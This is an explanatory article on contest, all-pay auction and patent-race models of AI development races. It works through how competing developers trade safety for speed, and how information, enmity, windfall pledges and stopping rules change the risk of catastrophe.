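# Contest and all-pay auction models of AI development races

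## Contests, all-pay auctions and patent races in economics

Contest models of AI development describe several developers who each spend money or give up safety for a better chance of building a powerful AI system before their rivals. Researchers use them to study when competition to be first makes developers less safe. Economists had already worked out the mathematics for lobbying, lawsuits, election campaigns and industrial research, where the losers also can't recover what they spent.

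In this literature, a contest is a competition in which each player spends resources such as money, effort or time to raise its chance of winning a prize. To predict what the players will do, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game, each player prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria, and the players can get stuck racing even though both would be better off holding back.

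If AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to slow down has no effect unless someone enforces it, whereas in a stag hunt each side only needs good reason to believe that the other will stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue that which game they are in depends on the size of the danger. When the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from scaling up, a firm in their model keeps developing regardless of what its rival does, but when the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if the rival stops too.

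### The Tullock contest

A contest success function is the formula that turns the players' efforts into each player's probability of winning. The simplest one treats effort like lottery tickets, so a player who spends x_i wins with probability x_i divided by everybody's total spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending money to win a privilege such as a monopoly.

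Take n players and a prize worth V to each. If a player's rivals together spend S, its expected profit from spending x is V·x/(x + S) − x. It keeps spending until one more unit of money buys exactly one unit of expected prize, which happens when V·S/(x + S)² = 1. Since the players are identical, S is (n − 1)x in equilibrium, and solving for x gives

x = (n − 1)V/n².

With a prize of 100, two players spend 25 each, or 50 in total, while five players spend 16 each, or 80 in total. As more players join, each spends less, but total spending rises towards the value of the prize. Expected profit per player falls from 25 with two players to 4 with five.

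Applying this result to AI requires a choice between individual and total effort, and the Tullock formula doesn't determine which is relevant. If effort stands for safety given up, more rivals reduce the amount each developer gives up, which is what matters if the danger comes only from the system that wins. But they also increase the total, which is what matters if every developer's haste adds to the danger.

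Players are rarely identical, and *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium for the general case in which they value the prize differently. If two players value the prize at 100 and 60, the stronger spends about 23.4 and the weaker about 14.1, for a total of 37.5. A third player joins only if it values the prize at more than 37.5, because below that even its first unit of spending would return less than it cost.

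Players also spend more on a contest when the loser doesn't have to pay. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2012), in *Strategically Equivalent Contests*, discuss such a contest, in which the loser is like an entrepreneur who borrows to fund research and goes bankrupt when the project fails. Two players competing for a prize worth 100 then spend 33 each, compared with 25 when the loser also pays.

### The all-pay auction

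Luck matters a lot in a Tullock contest, where a player who spends twice as much as its rival still loses a third of the time. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins, and every bidder pays its bid.

With this small change, no predictable bid is stable. Suppose two bidders each value the prize at 100. If one always bid 40, the other would bid a little more and take the prize, and the first would then do better by raising its bid or bidding nothing. In equilibrium, each instead picks a bid at random between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Against such an opponent, a bid of x wins with probability x/100, so it brings in x on average and costs x. Every bid breaks even on average, so the bidders are willing to randomise. Each spends 50 on average, so together they spend the whole value of the prize, and neither expects a profit. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in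 *The all-pay auction with complete information*, proved that with three or more equal bidders there are infinitely many equilibria, including some in which a bidder always stays out, but in all of them expected profits are zero and the bids add up on average to the value of the prize.

Now suppose the two bidders value the prize at 100 and 60. The weaker bidder will never bid more than 60, so the stronger one doesn't need to either. The stronger bidder randomises evenly between 0 and 60, for an average bid of 30. The weaker bidder bids zero 40% of the time and otherwise randomises evenly over the same range, for an average of 18. The stronger bidder's expected profit is 40, and the weaker bidder's is zero. A third bidder who values the prize at less than 60 always bids zero.

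| Value of the prize to the two players | Tullock contest: spending | All-pay auction: average bids |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| 100 and 60 | 23.4 + 14.1 = 37.5 | 30 + 18 = 48 |

Close rivals waste the most, and weak ones drop out. The effect is much stronger in the auction, where the gap in values cuts total spending by more than half; in the Tullock contest it cuts it by a quarter. Baye and colleagues point out that a difference in values can equally well stand for a difference in ability, since a player who gets more out of each unit of effort behaves like one who wants the prize more. That makes the result easy to carry over to laboratories with unequal talent or computing power: two that are neck and neck should push hardest. ("Waste" is the players' view of it. When the spending goes on research instead of lobbying, the rest of society may be glad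 of it, or may not.)

### Patent races

Unlike the two models so far, patent race models include time. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979), each of n firms pays for research at the start and finishes at a random date. The more a firm pays, the higher its discovery rate, which is its chance of success at each moment given that it hasn't succeeded yet. The first firm to finish wins the prize.

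Suppose a firm's discovery rate equals its spending. Loury's own version is different in that returns eventually diminish. Whenever the first discovery arrives, the chance that a particular firm made it is that firm's share of the combined rate. A firm that spends 3 against a rival's 1 is therefore first 75% of the time. This is the Tullock formula again, but here it follows from the discovery process instead of being assumed.

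Patent race models also describe when the discovery is made. The average wait for the first discovery is one divided by the firms' combined rate of discovery, so it depends on their total spending. Loury found that each firm invests less as more firms enter, as in the Tullock contest, but the discovery still comes sooner on average. He also found that the firms invest more than they would if they maximised their joint profit, because each ignores the harm its spending does to the others' chances. No firm chooses the combined pace that results, which is a concern when the technology is dangerous.

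Discounting makes the match slightly inexact. If a firm discounts the future at rate r, its expected return becomes V·x/(r + total spending), so discounting has the same effect on its payoff as another rival whose spending is fixed at r.

According to Chowdhury and Sheremeta, *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) identified conditions under which patent races and research tournaments give players the same expected payoffs as a Tullock contest. Under these conditions, economists can apply theorems about one game to the other. However, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, note that innovation tournaments are equivalent to a Tullock contest with an endogenous prize, one whose size depends on what happens in the game.

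### Decisiveness

The Tullock contest and the all-pay auction differ in how much a small lead in effort improves a player's chance of winning. One way to move between them is to raise each player's effort to a power before computing the chances of winning. With a power of 2, two players competing for a prize of 100 spend 50 each, so their combined spending equals the prize. As the power grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win, and Baye and colleagues observe that the contest becomes the all-pay auction.

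Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a different route, which makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between the players' efforts instead of their ratio. The result is a logistic curve, the S-shape familiar from statistics. With two players, the one whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−m·d)),

where m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Take a lead of 0.1. At m = 1 the leader wins 52.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. At m = 10 it wins 73%, and at m = 50 it wins 99.3%. With infinite decisiveness the leader always wins.

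The choice of form matters when a player spends nothing. Under the Tullock formula, that player is certain to lose to a rival who spends anything. The logistic form gives the player some chance of winning, and a decent one if m is low, so it suits a modeller who believes that a cautious AI developer could still come first by luck.

Decisiveness is important in arguments about AI races because it determines how much a team lowers its chance of winning by being cautious. Suppose one of two evenly matched teams could gain 0.01 in performance by skipping a test. At m = 1, this would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 50.25%, so only a reckless team would do it. At m = 50, its chance would rise to 62%. *Racing to the Precipice*, the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that brought this kind of analysis to AI, takes the extreme case in which the best performer is certain to win.

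### An all-pay model of the race to AGI

*The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) models AI development as a contest whose prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can apply its intelligence to any kind of problem, as a person can. Naudé and Dimitri call this an all-pay contest because every team pays, but the highest bidder does not automatically win. A team that spends x succeeds with probability a·x/(b + total spending). This is Tullock's share with two additions: a ceiling a, the best chance that the team's technology allows, and a term b for the difficulty of the research. With b in the formula, it is possible that nobody succeeds.

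Their teams want the highest chance of winning they can get without expecting a loss. Each is therefore willing to spend until total spending reaches its break-even point, a/c − b, where c is the cost of a unit of effort. Only the team with the highest break-even point enters. For illustration, suppose the prize is worth 1, both teams have b = 0.1 and c = 1, and their ceilings, a, are 0.6 and 0.5. Their break-even points are 0.5 and 0.4. The stronger team spends 0.5 and succeeds half the time. The weaker team stays out because total spending already exceeds its break-even point. Naudé and Dimitri conclude from this result that the number of teams in an AGI race is unlikely ever to be very large.

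That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed goal. If the stronger team maximises profit instead, it spends less and the weaker team enters. With the same numbers, the stronger team spends about 0.08 and the weaker about 0.32, and the weaker team is three times as likely to build AGI. Taken literally, the original result also allows more than one team to compete only in an exact tie, which is hard to reconcile with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all competing at once. Near-ties and mixed motives could explain why so many compete, but the model would then be less useful for predicting how many will.

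Naudé and Dimitri next add an intermediate prize, a commercially valuable system that falls short of AGI. The prize raises the return on every unit of research, so teams invest more and AGI becomes more likely. They take this as a reason for more urgent public control. They also recommend that governments create intermediate prizes through public procurement, where the buyer can demand safety constraints and coordinate the teams. These positions are in tension because procurement prizes would also make AGI more likely, so the case for procurement depends on the constraints working.

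Their other main proposal is a tax on the winner that rises with how unfriendly its AGI is, up to 100%. A tax at rate t lowers a team's break-even point to (1 − t)a/c − b, and a high enough tax keeps every team out. Whoever levies the tax would have to be able to measure friendliness and collect from the owner of a hostile AGI. A more basic limitation is that teams in this model choose only how much to invest and cannot trade safety for speed. The model therefore shows that the tax makes AGI less likely, but not that it would lead a team to build AGI more carefully.

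None of these models includes a disaster that also harms the losers unless a modeller adds one. The loser of a Tullock contest, an all-pay auction or a patent race loses only what it spent. Letting rivals harm each other is not enough to capture the effect of such a disaster. Chowdhury and Sheremeta show that if each unit of a rival's spending lowers a player's payoff by a fixed amount, win or lose, equilibrium efforts do not change, because the player cannot affect that harm by changing its own spending. In an AI disaster, by contrast, a developer's own haste puts its own stake at risk along with everyone else's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that Armstrong and his co-authors modelled this by setting every firm's payoff to zero after a disaster. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) adds this risk to a contest over arrival dates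 that descends from Loury's patent race. In that model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain, and each lab weighs only its own part of that loss when it decides how fast to go.

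## Racing to the Precipice: safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a team can go faster only by being less careful, and the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster for everyone. Each of n teams has a capability c, its strength in the race before accounting for safety, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

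A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the safe AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping all safety adds 1 to a team's score, while a lucky draw of capability can add as much as μ. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly affects the score and the teams take no precautions. The examples below use μ = 1.5 unless otherwise stated.

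A losing team suffers no harm from the safety it gave up, because nobody ever switches on its AI. The model is therefore related to the all-pay auction but closer to an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where only the winner pays. At e = 1 it matches the sealed-bid auction exactly, with capability as the prize's value to the bidder, the score as the bid, and safety as the winner's profit.

### When no team knows any capability

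In one case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Because the teams have no information that distinguishes them, they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team trim its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the team gains ε·es/μ. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

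s = μ/(en),

with a cap of 1. Two teams with e = 1 choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% risk of disaster. Five teams choose 0.3, for a risk of 70%.

In a Tullock contest, extra rivals make each player put in less effort, because that effort is lost whether the player wins or loses. In "Racing to the Precipice", extra rivals make each team give up more safety. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the cut hurts the team only if it wins, which happens less often with more rivals.

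### When each team knows its own capability

In equilibrium, stronger teams end up with higher scores, so a team that knows only its own capability c wins if all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (c/μ)^(n−1). If the team cuts its safety by ε, it also overtakes rivals slightly stronger than itself, and it overtakes more of them when scores are closer together. If safety rises with capability at a rate s′, scores rise at a rate of only 1 − s′, so the cut takes the team past rivals up to ε/(1 − s′) stronger.

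Setting the gain equal to the added risk, as before, and cancelling common terms gives

e(n − 1)s = c(1 − s′).

A straight line s = kc solves this if e(n − 1)k = 1 − k, so the equilibrium is

s = c/(en − e + 1),

again with a cap of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. The stronger of the two has a capability of 1 on average, so the winner's safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%. With five teams the best has an average capability of 1.25, but it chooses only a fifth of that, and the risk is 75%.

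A team that knows its own capability takes at least as much risk as it would without that knowledge. Since e is at most 1, en − e + 1 is never smaller than en, so even a team with the highest possible capability is no more careful than one that doesn't know its capability. A weak team is far less careful, because it will probably lose the race anyway and so risks little by cutting safety.

### When capabilities are public

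If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Say the leader has safety s and is ahead of the runner-up by L in capability. To draw level, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to s − L, and winning would then be worth s − L to it. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − L ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ L/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition:

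s = L/e,

or 1 if the lead is larger than e. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 if e = 1 and 0.6 if e = 0.5.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the runner-up's choice of safety level, which Armstrong and colleagues don't give. It is (1 − e) times the leader's safety level. This makes the two scores equal whenever the lead is smaller than e, so the leader can't add any safety without losing the race.

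The average lead is μ/(n + 1), or 0.5 with two teams and 0.25 with five. At e = 1, these leads would give risks of 50% and 75%, the same as when each team knows only its own capability. The true risks are slightly higher because safety can't exceed 1, so the part of a lead beyond 1 doesn't reduce risk any further.

| Teams and enmity, with μ = 1.5 | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
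|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75.0% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

### Is information dangerous?

In the table, nearly all the added danger from information comes from teams learning their own capability. Learning about rivals' capabilities adds at most two percentage points, and it makes the race safer when enmity is 0.5. The table therefore only partly supports the claim in Armstrong and colleagues' abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

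Knowing rivals' capabilities raises the risk much more when skill matters more. At μ = 4, with two teams and e = 1, the risk is zero if teams know no one's capability, including their own, 8.3% if each team knows only its own, and 22.9% if all capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When they are public, the winner can be dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. As μ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak shrinks like 1/μⁿ, but the chance of a close race shrinks only like 1/μ.

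Low enmity reverses the ranking because it helps more when capabilities are public. A leader can then be fully safe with a lead of only e, so the risk disappears as enmity approaches zero. With private information, a team needs a capability of at least 1 + e(n − 1) to be fully safe, and that threshold never falls below 1, however low enmity is. Weak teams' scores bunch together, so a team can overtake many possible rivals with a tiny cut in safety. For two teams at μ = 1.5, a risk of about 15% remains even when enmity is almost zero.

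Private information also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the winner is less likely to be a weak team when there are more teams to choose from. With these numbers, though, the winner falls short of the capability needed for full safety more often with five teams than with two (24% of the time against 14%), because that threshold is 3 instead of 1.5. But the best of five usually falls only slightly short, so the average disaster risk in those cases is one in six, compared with one in three for the best of two. I would not base a policy on a difference of 0.7 percentage points, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, saying that splitting teams would help only in very specific situations.

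### Races that the best team can lose

In the abstract of the 2016 journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues made their policy advice conditional on the results holding up "in more realistic models". Emery-Xu and colleagues tested two of the original model's assumptions: that the highest score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

They kept the trade-off between capability and safety but limited the race to two states and let luck affect the result. State i's expected payoff is

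s_i · P(i wins) + (1 − e) · s_j · P(j wins),

where the chance of winning follows the logistic contest success function with decisiveness m. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the limit in which m is infinite.

Learning a rival's capability then has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to win and the leader is unlikely to be overtaken. States that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger depends on m, as the case of two equally capable states shows. If both choose safety s, each has an even chance of winning, and lowering safety by ε raises that chance by εm/4. The gain is ε·es·m/4 and the loss is ε/2, so the two balance at s = 2/(em), capped at 1. Equal capability is the most dangerous case under public information, but it is also where adding some luck, which lowers m, improves safety fastest.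 With e = 0.9, equal rivals take no precautions when m is infinite, choose a safety level of 0.22 at m = 10 and 0.44 at m = 5, and are fully safe once m falls to about 2.2.

As decisiveness falls, states become careful more slowly under private information. The risk there comes mostly from weak states that gamble without knowing how far behind they are. The eventual winner is usually well ahead on score, so small changes in decisiveness barely alter its chances. In a simulation with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was riskier than private information when m was above 6 and safer when m was below 6. Complete ignorance was at least as safe as private information at every level of decisiveness.

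So whether developers should publish their progress depends on the contest's decisiveness, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures, citing the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast the remaining work accurately, and the work had become secret and hurried. This fits the model, but the world war may also explain the change.

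Their examples of the effect of information are similar. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile arsenal, hoping the United States would give up the race. American planners couldn't check the claims and believed they were behind, so they built faster. By the time they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed publicly that the race was close, and the Americans hurried their own satellite programme. These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it. The authors picked one case for each combination of gap and information, and the danger in the missile case came from a larger arsenal rather than from less care in building it.

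Allowing the loser to cause a disaster makes the race more dangerous in all three information cases. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by defining overall safety as a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. For two teams that know nothing about capability, with e = 1, μ = 1.5 and infinite decisiveness, the risk is 25% when only the winner's safety counts. When both teams' safety counts equally, each team's safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the risk rises to 62.5%.

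This is because safety has become a public good. Part of each team's caution now protects an AI that its rival owns, and a team with e = 1 does not value that protection. Emery-Xu and colleagues were considering races that proceed through a series of hazardous tests, where a team can do damage long before anyone knows who has won. The 2013 model is too optimistic for such races, even though its assumption of infinite decisiveness usually makes its estimates more pessimistic.

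Both models are played in a single round, so a team cannot change its decision, and the question of whether it can see that its rival has stopped does not arise. Fudenberg and Koh make this latter point about the older model.

### Enmity and the cost of losing

In every version of the model so far, lower enmity either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. Enmity, e, is how much a team loses when its rival wins, divided by how much it loses in a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why it might be high. The rivals may be hostile, as the United States and Germany were in the 1940s, or the technology may be so powerful that coming second is a serious loss in itself.

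The ratio also falls if the disaster is worse. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that choose between racing to superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. They give a safe win a value of 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. Letting C exceed 1 is less of a departure from Armstrong and colleagues than they suggest, because adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C gives the older payoffs, with the enmity e equal to W/(1 + C). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the enmity is 0.1 or less.

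For two equally capable states in a fairly decisive race (m = 10), a mutual pause is stable under their formula if C is at least 1.6 when the winner takes everything, or at least 0.8 when the loser keeps 30% of the prize. Both thresholds correspond to an enmity of about 0.39. A state that pauses can still win in this model, so "pausing" means proceeding with full precautions, a weaker commitment than giving up the technology.

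Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that the laggard's behavior depends on how hostile the competitors are. When they are only moderately adversarial, or the laggard isn't very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. When they are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Such a gamble is impossible in Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, where the leader always wins and a bigger lead always makes it more careful. If *Safety Not Guaranteed* is right, holding back a highly adversarial rival that is already close could increase the risk. The paper also warns of risk compensation, in which making the riskiest technologies safer encourages states that were avoiding them to use them, which can cancel or even reverse the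 benefit.

Another way to lower enmity is to make losing the race less harmful. *The Windfall Clause* proposes that AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI (AI that changes most of society irreversibly). The pledge would apply only above a high threshold. The non-profit Future of Life Institute gives the example of a single company generating 1% of world GDP.

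In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add the pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms don't value the donation as much as keeping the money, and d measures how much they dislike it, on the same scale as enmity. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

The race between the two teams with e = 1 and public capabilities carries a 51.9% risk. If they pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.4, effective enmity falls to 0.625 and the risk to 35.9%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.35, because it gives up part of a prize it would probably never have collected. Pledging the whole prize removes the incentive to race and raises the payoff to 0.6. Teams that don't yet know who will lead would accept even the full pledge for any d below 0.76.

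A firm that already knows it is far ahead may refuse to sign. If its lead allows full safety without the pledge, signing costs it money and brings no benefit. A firm with a smaller lead still has reason to join. For example, a leader whose safety would otherwise be 0.3 gains from a suitable pledge as long as d is below about 0.77. Bova and his co-authors make the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit from the safer race without pledging its own profits.

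Enforcement is harder because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. The model also treats the prize as something the winner can divide and hand over, which is reasonable for profits. But if rivals mainly fear the winner's military or political power, a donation to good causes would leave much of their enmity in place.

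## Later models: more firms, limited resources and the choice to stop

Real developers have limited money and computing power and can stop partway, unlike the teams in "Racing to the Precipice". Several models published in 2026 add these features, but their results differ on whether a more dangerous technology makes developers more careful.

### Splitting a limited budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while investing in safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a disaster. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from AGI if the market is below a critical size. Above that size,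 they expect to lose but race anyway.

A small patent race (an illustration, not their model) has the same properties. Suppose each firm puts a share z of its resources into speed. Its discovery rate is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability z. The first firm to finish gets 1 if its AGI is safe, the others get nothing, and a disaster costs every firm 1. Let W be a firm's expected payoff from the race. A little more speed makes a discovery more likely now, but also more dangerous, which is worth 1 − 4z at the margin. It also brings the race to an end, which costs the firm W. The two balance when

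z = (1 − W)/4.

Firms that expect more from the race therefore hurry less. Suppose the whole industry would need a year on average to build AGI if it put everything into speed, and firms discount the future at 10% a year. Two firms each put 22% of their resources into speed, so the risk of disaster is 22%. If five firms share the same resources, the risk is 27%. Each of the five has a smaller chance of the prize but still suffers the full harm from a disaster, whoever causes it, so W is lower.

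The critical market size in this example is three firms, where W is exactly zero. With five firms, each expects to lose 0.09, but one that dropped out would expect to lose 0.19, because the other four could still cause a disaster and it would have no chance of winning. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda making the same point, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

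Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the extra resources reduce the danger when the number of firms is below the critical size and increase it when the number is above. In the example, multiplying each firm's resources by ten lowers the risk from 22% to 20% with two firms and raises it from 27% to 28% with five. Two firms expect to gain, so reaching the end of the race sooner makes their position more valuable and gives them more reason to protect it. Five firms expect to lose, and extra resources bring that loss closer, which has the opposite effect. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

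*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, players choose how far to push an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. A second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make the players less reckless. These players have no budget to divide, so adding a player does not shift resources from safety to speed.

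### Stopping when the rival can see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. This is a shared hazard, a risk that one developer's speed creates and all developers bear. The risk depends on how far the more advanced firm has got. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have.

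At each moment, a firm can advance a little further, which raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It wants to continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the hazard rate, which measures the risk of that loss.

This puts an upper limit on how far the technology goes. The limit is the point at which a firm level with a rival that has just stopped would stop too. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and also stop, so neither goes further. There is also a lower limit, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. In this model, a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from advancing, so the last firm to stop always reaches at least the lower limit.

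In one of their examples, a firm's profit is a prize that grows at rate β with its own technology, multiplied by its market share. The share follows the logistic formula with decisiveness γ. For a firm level with its rival, advancing raises profit at a rate of β + γ/2, where β comes from better technology and γ/2 from customers taken from the rival. The hazard starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ, so it catches up with the gain at

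ceiling = (1/κ) · ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

With β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the ceiling and the floor are both about 1.0 if market shares don't depend on who is ahead (γ = 0). At γ = 1, the ceiling rises to about 3.5 and the floor to about 1.9. The chance of a disaster before the firms stop is 22% if they stop at 1.0, 44% at 1.9 and 78% at 3.5.

If the two firms could bind each other to a common limit, they would choose 1.0 even at γ = 1, because neither takes customers from the other when they advance together. Without such an agreement, they go much further. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh compute, where one firm has the role of stopping first, these numbers take both firms to the ceiling unless γ is above about 1.8. Perfect observation does end the race, but by then the firms have accepted a 78% risk.

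#### Slow news and doubtful rivals

If a firm takes time to notice that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. With a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop still exist. With a short delay, each firm would like to stop second, so both overshoot the ceiling, but by less the shorter the delay is. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, slow detection alone makes racing forever an equilibrium only if the average delay is more than 15 times the average time a continuing race takes to end in disaster.

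Doubt about whether the rival is rational is more harmful. Suppose each firm might be a type that irrationally never stops. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms think the chance that their rival is rational is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, a firm can benefit from stopping first. If that chance is 50%, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4%.

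These thresholds are low because the example's technology is so dangerous that a rational firm strongly prefers to stop. They also apply only to the behavior of rational firms. If each of the two firms has a 50% chance of being the type that never stops, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them is, which makes disaster certain.

Faster detection can also make it harder for the firms to stop. A firm loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, which undermines a plan to stop at the same moment. Faster detection does help a firm that is willing to stop first, because the rival responds sooner. If the firms put the chance of a rational rival at about 8%, the simultaneous stop becomes unworkable when the average detection delay falls below 2.3 units, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

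In the 2013 model, information meant knowing how capable the teams were, whereas here it means knowing whether a rival has stopped. A policy can provide one kind of information without the other. For example, monitoring whether a data centre is training a new model could show that a company has stopped without revealing how capable its best system is.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the assumption that stopping is permanent. Firms can pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger arises only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. When that danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and pacing (keeping capabilities in step with safety) is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is. Faster safety research favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when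 safety research is almost as fast as capability research can go. Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm that develops systems privately before deploying them can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

### The pace of a race with shared hazard

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and coordinating. His model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to customers. The labs share the hazard, as in *Racing to Ruin*.

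A logistic contest over arrival dates decides who wins the commercial prize, and a lead of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Going slower costs a lab some of those odds but gives safety research more time. Gan therefore asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab accepts it. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the answer is the monthly discount rate r, or 0.25 percentage points. For a lab that is racing, it is

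N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ is the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3 points, 33 times as much. The first term is N·r because each lab counts only its own third of the hazard it creates. The contest supplies the other 7.5 points.

| Regime | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
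|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is less close to a halt than it looks, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. By month 69, 0.06% of that power is about three times what a racing lab uses for research at the start. If a slower race also slowed investment in chips, labs using the same share for research would take longer to finish.

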